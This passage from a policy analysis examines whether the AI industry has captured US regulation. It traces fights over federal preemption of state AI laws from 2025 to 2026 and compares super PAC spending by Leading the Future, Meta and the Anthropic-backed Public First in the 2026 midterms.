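Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, made a more careful case for the moratorium. He wanted AI regulation, but thought a pause would give Congress time to get it right. Tech Policy Press published the counterargument that the clause "does not create a national AI standard. It creates a vacuum". The moratorium set no deadline for Congress and would not have ended early if Congress did nothing. Companies that were happy without rules would have had no reason to bargain over them for ten years.

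The reply goes too far in predicting "no lawsuits", because laws that apply to everyone, such as those on fraud and negligence, would have survived. States would have lost the power to impose requirements specifically on AI companies, and Congress offered nothing to replace it. The proposal closely fits the description of corrosive capture, but it failed.

### What the 99 to 1 vote shows

Not all of the 99 senators who voted to strike the clause opposed preemption. Cruz himself voted to strike it, though he had written it. Once his deal with Blackburn collapsed, his allies had little reason to defend the clause, since their party was trying to finish the budget bill before 4 July. Still, the vote suggests that the sponsors could not find a majority for this version, and Axios (2025) reported that the moratorium had struggled to win enough support.

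The failure of the override is still a problem for the reverse capture thesis, even if industry money can buy a hearing in Congress. The trade groups had the support of the committee chair and a House majority, and the bill could pass with Republican votes alone. They lost anyway, largely because Republican state officials wanted to keep their own laws.

Still, the moratorium's supporters gained something by getting it considered. A ten-year ban on state AI laws, with no federal standard attached, passed one chamber, and its opponents spent weeks defending laws they already had. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed in 2024 mentioned agenda-setting far more often than donations, and the moratorium looks more like agenda-setting than vote-buying.

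Republican leaders tried again within five months. In November 2025 Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said they were looking to put a ban on enforcing state AI laws into the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Trump endorsed the idea. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, called it "a poison pill", and congressional opponents wrote to the leaders of both chambers on 26 November. Negotiators left the ban out of the bill, according to McGuireWoods Consulting's *Executive Order Targets State AI Regulation Through Federal Preemption* (2026).

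Jonathan Walter, a civil rights advocate, told Quinlan that this persistence reflected the technology industry's priorities and "what their lobbying dollars are going toward". He may be right, but Trump gave his own reasons, including a complaint about "Woke AI".

### The executive order of December 2025

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, which appears in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A president can tell federal agencies what to do, but he cannot repeal a state law. Only Congress can preempt one, or an agency using a power that Congress gave it. A court can also strike down a state law that violates the Constitution. Trump therefore told his officials to look for ways to use these routes:

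- The attorney general was to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws.
- The commerce secretary was to list "onerous" state laws and withhold some broadband money from the states that had them.
- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard that would override state ones.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state rules that change a model's "truthful outputs".

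Trump also asked his advisers to draft a preemption law for Congress that would leave state child-safety laws alone. That exception covers only the draft legislation, so the order does not stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law.

Gibson Dunn (2025), a law firm that advises companies, thought the agencies were unlikely to find a legal basis for broad preemption and told businesses to keep complying with state law. Crowell & Moring (2025), another such firm, noted that the order lacks the force of law and that state laws would probably stay in effect even while the government challenged them in court.

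An executive order can still frighten legislators. The White House also pressured Republican allies in Florida and Utah directly, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026*. Legislators of both parties kept regulating AI anyway, as Levy (2026) reported in *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI*.

Colorado is the state where the attempts are most likely to have had a real effect. Its 2024 AI Act, which aimed to stop algorithms from discriminating, was the only state law Trump singled out in the order. xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according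 to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

An AI company sued over Colorado's law, and the state weakened it. This is the strongest evidence for the thesis in the preemption fight, but state officials had doubts long before the lawsuits. Governor Polis voiced reservations when he signed the original act, and the legislature had already postponed it. The suits may have sped up a retreat that was going to happen anyway.

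### Preemption with something in return

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities, and some officials who had dismissed the risks of AI began to take them seriously. On 4 June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Unlike the moratorium, it would also have given frontier developers federal duties.

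The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares these duties with the state laws in detail. The main differences are below, along with Bullock's view of how much power each government would have to set standards.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | June 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Independent audits | None | None | Every six months |
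| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million per violation per day |
| Power to set minimum standards | Very little | Some | Broad |

Bullock thinks the federal rules would be better than the state ones for frontier safety. The Commerce Department could set a minimum quality for safety frameworks, so a company could no longer comply by publishing almost nothing. It would also license auditors. Illinois also requires audits but doesn't license auditors, so Bullock expects companies there to choose whichever auditor gives them the least trouble.

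Even this part of the draft had weaknesses. New Yorkers would have lost their faster reporting deadline, and it was unclear what would happen to a developer that ignored its auditor's findings. Much also depended on Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns. If his department wrote weak rules, supervision could be merely nominal, like the kind the lawyer Richard Olney welcomed for the railroads.

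The larger problem was that the draft would have overridden many other laws. Bullock argues that courts would look at a state law's effect as well as its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court threw out a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law did not let states do. On the same reasoning, the draft would probably have overridden a Texas law against developing AI systems meant to produce child sexual abuse material, California's rule that developers summarise their training data, and Colorado's new law. States would also have lost the chance to pass stronger laws as AI improved. Bullock concludes that the draft as written would have done more harm than good.

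The draft was therefore only partly corrosive, since it would have strengthened the rules on catastrophic risk but removed other rules without replacing them. More than 200 state legislators, 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans, asked Congress to remove the preemption, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, had already run advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state laws, so both sides were spending money.

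It is also unclear whether the industry got what it wanted. Public Citizen said Big Tech was "celebrating" the draft, but the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) lists industry groups among the draft's opponents. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium and spent months looking for a Democrat to join him, so preemption may have been his own long-standing aim.

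On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, states could not add new duties for AI developers on transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reporting, all of which the bill covers with federal duties. It would leave in place state laws that protect minors, govern how people use or deploy AI, or apply to everyone. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

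This is close to the exchange Bullock had called "a very reasonable compromise", in which states give up frontier safety laws for a stronger federal one. That is hard to call corrosive. It doesn't look much like an entry barrier either, because the strictest oversight falls on developers with revenue above $5 billion that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years.

### Influence or deadlock?

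As of December 2026, no federal statute overrides state AI laws. The FRONTIER Act has not left committee. In July the FTC asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law can override state laws like Colorado's original act, but EPIC disputes that the commission has this power. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January. Trahan now wants "floor preemption", under which states could keep any law more protective than the federal one. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork of state laws to continue, though they think the new Congress could pass a federal standard. That standard would still need Trump's signature or a veto override.

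The AI industry's trade groups spent 2025 asking Congress for a federal law and did not get one, yet critics often treat the lack of such a law as proof of the industry's power. Inaction may be the groups' second choice because it spares the industry federal duties, but it also leaves in place the state laws they complained about.

Ordinary deadlock explains much of this. Most Republicans who wanted a federal law wanted it to replace state laws, most Democrats refused to give those up without strong federal protections, and each side could block the other. Congress can act on AI when few people object, as it did in April 2025 when it passed penalties for sharing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones.

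Evidence of capture might be a bill with federal duties and no preemption that had the votes to pass, until a committee chair shelved it after companies complained. The preemption fight offers no such case. Industry may have had more influence over the terms of the bargain. According to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), the White House was sceptical of any approach that put strict requirements on companies, and had asked for a "minimally burdensome" standard in its own March proposal. The public record doesn't show whether companies persuaded officials to hold out for those terms. If they did, they helped cause the deadlock.

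## Leading the Future and the 2026 midterms

In August 2025, less than two months after the Senate removed the moratorium from the budget bill, some of the moratorium's supporters set out to change who sat in Congress through Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that supports candidates who favour light regulation of AI and attacks candidates who want more. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, became its main backers. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million push against tougher AI laws* that a16z and OpenAI had both supported the moratorium.

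### The network and its donors

Nearly all the money came from four people. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for 2025 lists $25 million from a16z, half of it attributed to each of the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each. The firm and its founders gave another $25 million in early 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. These contributions total about $75 million.

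*Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) cites federal filings for a larger total of $125 million from the same donors, but this appears to count some money twice. The 2025 filing lists a16z's $25 million once as the firm's gift and again as its founders' shares. If the 2026 gift is listed the same way, adding up every line gives exactly $125 million. Leading the Future had paid out about $52 million by November and ended the cycle with just over $20 million, which fits the lower figure.

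The network also claims to have raised more than its filings show. It said it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to NOTUS, and more than $140 million by the following spring. Those totals include money raised by affiliated nonprofits, which don't have to name their donors, and may include pledges. The Brockmans promised another $25 million for 2026, according to Attack of the Fanboy, but *Leading the Future*, a tally of the filings by technology writer Molly White's project Citation Needed, lists only their first $25 million.

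Leading the Future passes money to Think Big, which spends on Democrats, and American Mission, which spends on Republicans, and buys no election advertising itself. A third super PAC, Building the Future, appeared in October 2026 to support candidates who favour data centres. By Citation Needed's count, the network spent $37.6 million on 50 federal races: $18.8 million supporting Republicans, $10.6 million supporting Democrats, $8.2 million opposing one Democrat, and nothing opposing Republicans.

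At its launch, the network promised to fight policies that hold back innovation, make AI's benefits harder to deliver or "enable China to gain global AI superiority", and to fight the people who support them. It wants one federal framework in place of state laws, and one of its leaders, Josh Vlasto, has said this should have "strong and smart guardrails", so the network does not openly oppose all regulation. It is still much easier to tell what this spending was for than it was with the lobbying disclosures, because the group announced its purpose and then named its targets.

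### How a super PAC can influence people it never attacks

Leading the Future copied the method of Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in the 2024 elections. Vlasto also works for Fairshake, and a16z was one of its largest donors. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as raising a very large fund, using it to punish candidates who favour regulation, and giving money to allies and potential allies in both parties. In 2024 Fairshake spent $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary and helped unseat Sherrod Brown, an Ohio senator who was sceptical of cryptocurrency.

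A legislator who wants to sponsor an AI safety bill might drop it if she thinks the network could spend $8 million against her, even if she doubts it would beat her. Dropping the bill would probably lose her few votes. A Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people ranked AI 29th among 39 issues in importance to voters (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). A single attack may also deter other legislators, since they can all see it.

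Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that these groups are partly "sending a signal to other politicians". White similarly said in an NPR report, WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law, but that the winning side could use its victories as a threat. David Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, backs a separate group, Innovation Council Action. It plans to score legislators on their support for Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to decide whom to support or oppose.

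The threat doesn't depend on voters hearing about AI, because politicians know who paid for the advertisements. Koltai analysed more than 300 online video advertising campaigns and found that they often did not mention AI. One advertisement from Think Big praised a Utah Democrat for fighting "against MAGA", while one from American Mission called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Voters could not tell from these that AI policy was the motive, so a victory would be weak evidence of what voters think of regulation.

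This kind of influence is hard to measure because, when the threat works, nobody introduces the bill. Evidence that legislators dropped AI bills after the network attacked a colleague would be persuasive, especially if they had no other reason to retreat. So far, the best-documented cases are of legislators who did not retreat, though those who were frightened off are unlikely to tell a reporter. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill, campaigned against AI money and won his June primary. According to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, he plans to keep working on AI policy in the state Senate.

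### Meta's super PACs and the Delaware companies

Meta set up its own super PACs instead of joining Leading the Future, and aimed them mainly at state politics. One spent more than $1.2 million on state-level primaries in Texas, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an anonymous tracker, lists a committee for Illinois. It also lists two larger funds, of $45 million and $20 million, and described both as dormant in June. The $20 million fund is for California, where Google and Meta also back another super PAC for legislative races.

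Meta's vice-president for public policy, Brian Rice, said the company would support candidates who "recognize California's vital role in AI development", according to The Verge's *Meta created its own super PAC to politically kneecap its AI rivals*. Focusing on states makes sense if the aim is to influence regulation, since that is where legislators have been passing AI laws. State races are also cheaper than federal ones. Meta could spend the $65 million in its two accounts, but the tracker had found only $1.9 million in actual spending by June.

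There is also a dispute about where Leading the Future's money went. *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) summarises a complaint that Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for stricter election finance rules, filed with the Federal Election Commission on 5 May 2026. Think Big had reported paying 96.8% of its disbursements, more than $6.4 million, to one newly formed company. American Mission had paid 94.4%, more than $4.1 million, to another. The two companies were formed on the same day, according to Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending*. Both are registered in Delaware and use mail centres as their official addresses, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026).

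Federal law requires committees to disclose who really supplies their services, and the complaint alleges that the companies were shells that hid the actual suppliers. The sum had passed $30 million by late October, according to an Intercept analysis summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). If the allegation is right, the super PACs broke the law, but the affair is still poor evidence of capture. They would have hidden their contractors, not their donors, and Campaign Legal Center itself suggests that political consultants may simply not want to be seen working for an unpopular cause or for both parties at once.

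### New York's 12th District

The network's main target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who co-sponsored the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier AI. In October 2025 he entered the Democratic primary for an open congressional seat in Manhattan. An early advertisement against him said that laws like RAISE would create a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules. AI safety groups then backed him, and the race became by far the most expensive for both sides.

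Published totals differ mostly because they count different groups. Sledge gives $21.3 million for the Leading the Future and Public First networks together. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports more than $8.1 million against Bores and about $15 million for him, a total of roughly $23 million. WYSU also found more than $23 million in the two networks' filings. Rogelberg's $27 million also counts other groups that supported Bores, such as one that received $3.3 million from the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen. WYSU counts more than $29 million for all AI and technology groups.

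Filings show that $8.2 million was spent against Bores. Jobs and Democracy, Public First's super PAC for Democrats, spent $18.49 million on all its races, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). About $1.6 million of that went to a North Carolina congresswoman, so the PAC could have spent at most $17 million supporting Bores. Stan's figure of $15 million is therefore plausible, while Rogelberg's $19 million must include spending by outside groups. Using Stan's figure, the two networks spent about $23 million, nearly two-thirds of it in favour of Bores.

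Bores lost on 23 June to Micah Lasher, another assemblyman, who won 39% of the vote. The $8.2 million spent against Bores may not have decided the race, because Lasher was already the favourite and had help from a $10 million contribution by Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks and that the backlash lifted him "to within a few thousand votes" of winning. Calvin has an interest in saying so, but Leading the Future did not celebrate the result. A group that wanted to look dangerous would probably have celebrated if it thought it had beaten its chief opponent.

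The network spent $8.2 million opposing a supporter of AI regulation, but the winner, Lasher, also favours regulation. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act too, and he supports a moratorium on building data centres. In his victory speech he told both AI companies that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you".

The race was an ambiguous warning to other politicians. They saw that sponsoring an AI law could bring millions of dollars in attacks, but also almost twice as much in support, and that the attacks could make a little-known assemblyman famous.

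### The general election

Stan, citing White's tracker, reports that AI super PACs on both sides spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats over the whole cycle. Sledge reports that by late October only 5% of the groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance observers told him that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. Leading the Future kept $20 million, which it can still use as a threat in the next election.

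Leading the Future's largest spending on a competitive race came late. American Mission and Building the Future spent $4.8 million, or $5.2 million in Citation Needed's later count, supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline." Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. He had reason to distance OpenAI from an unpopular campaign, but the results supported his claim as far as winning seats goes.

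Such groups can still claim high win rates by backing more safe candidates, as *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows with Fairshake's 2026 results. A spokesman said Fairshake had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. White's slightly different count is 84 of 92, or 91%. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favourite. In the competitive races, where money could have mattered, it won only 10 of 18, or 56%. About half of its $154.5 million went to support candidates who lost.

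White found the same pattern in AI spending. The super PACs' candidates won the races that were never in doubt, but most of the money the groups spent on competitive races went to candidates who lost. She still sees a purpose in spending on safe seats, since it rewards loyalty. A safe incumbent will vote on AI bills for years and may remember who helped. Paul Jorgensen, who studies campaign finance, told The Texas Tribune that AI money "will certainly have an effect" on votes in Congress. This is a prediction, since the new members have not yet voted on anything.

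A general swing to the Democrats explains Leading the Future's November defeat more easily than voters' views on AI do. Democrats won both chambers, and half of Leading the Future's money had gone to supporting Republicans. Stan cites a Fortune tally of the closest races, in which most Republicans lost regardless of which AI network had supported them. If voters had been judging candidates on AI regulation, the Republicans Public First supported should have done better than those Leading the Future supported.

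The swing between parties cannot explain losses in primaries, though. AI and cryptocurrency groups "spent big and lost often" in the Illinois Democratic primaries in March, Fortune (2026) reported. Anger about AI may also have contributed to the swing. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes some Democratic victories to opposition to data centres, and voters rejected the centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on the same day. These voters were worried about construction near their homes and may not have had opinions about safety frameworks or audits.

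### The money on the other side

Public First, the network that spent most of the money supporting Bores, exists to oppose Leading the Future. Its parent, Public First Action, is a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety, transparency and stronger oversight, and opposes overriding state laws without adequate federal safeguards. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, is one of its leaders. Like Leading the Future, Public First has a super PAC for each party, Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans. Their advertisements, like Leading the Future's, often don't mention AI.

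Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026, and its donations had reached $40 million by November, according to Koltai. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* reports that the company specified that its first gift could not be used to "influence federal elections". That gift was therefore not supposed to pay for the advertisements supporting Bores.

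Public First Action nonetheless sent about $24 million to its super PACs. It could have done this without breaking the condition. In June it said it had raised $80 million, and only $20 million of that had come from Anthropic by then, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). But the condition achieves less than it seems to, because if Anthropic pays for the nonprofit's research and issue campaigns, the nonprofit can spend more of its other donors' money on elections. The nonprofit does not have to disclose those donors, so voters can't find out who paid for most of the advertising.

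Anthropic's staff also gave money that did go to elections. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, gave $1 million to the network's third super PAC, Public First, which passes money to the other two. According to Transformer's list of donors, Amodei and five colleagues gave about $3.2 million of the $4.9 million Public First had raised by the end of September.

The table compares the two networks, using the trackers' December counts for direct spending. Public First's total is the sum of the figures for Jobs and Democracy and those in Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026).

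| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Position on state AI laws | Replace them with one federal framework | Keep them unless federal safeguards are adequate |
| Money raised, by its own account | More than $140 million by spring 2026 | $80 million by June 2026 |
| Direct spending on federal races | $37.6 million | $26.4 million |
| Spending on the Bores race | $8.2 million against | About $15 million for |

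Leading the Future spent about $1.40 for every dollar from Public First, so Brendan Steinhauser's complaint that all the money opposes regulation is wrong about elections. Including Meta's funds would widen the gap. So would including the $25 million that The Decoder reports Brockman gave to Trump's super PAC, MAGA Inc., though that group supports Trump on every issue. Including Larsen's group would narrow the gap a little.

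The industry's total spending is therefore weak evidence for or against the reverse capture thesis. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors, including OpenAI's president and Anthropic, and argues that such sums drown out ordinary voters. That is a reasonable complaint about American elections, but the report treats two groups that spent millions of dollars fighting each other as one campaign. Anyone arguing about corrosive capture has to consider the two groups separately.

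### Is Anthropic buying protection?

Anthropic's donations are the best evidence so far for the original capture objection. Anthropic is a leading developer and has spent $40 million to promote regulation of its own industry. It competes with OpenAI for customers, staff and investors, and White told WYSU that the fight between the super PACs "really mirrors the corporate competition" between the two companies. Kovacevich thinks Leading the Future might never have existed if Anthropic had not promoted state AI laws. Anthropic's spending is deliberate, organised action by a company with a commercial interest, which is part of what Carpenter and Moss require.

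However, the rules it supports do not fit entry-barrier capture well, because RAISE and California's SB 53 bind Anthropic but largely spare the start-ups that might compete with it. Anthropic could still gain an edge over large rivals if it can comply more cheaply, but the duties are too light for that edge to be worth close to $40 million. Anthropic may hope for stricter duties later.

Some of Public First's smaller donors also make the commercial explanation less likely. An employee of Google DeepMind gave $250,000 to the network, and an employee of Meta's AI laboratory gave $100,000 across two of its super PACs. They had no obvious reason to protect Anthropic from competition. They probably gave because they worry about AI, and some of Anthropic's staff may have given for the same reason, even if they also own shares in the company.

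Public First's money also has not produced a law that harms the public. Bores lost, and New York had passed RAISE before Anthropic made its first donation. Leading the Future's election spending has not produced a law either. Public First's money from unnamed donors is still troubling, because nobody outside the group can check whether those donors would profit from the rules it wants.
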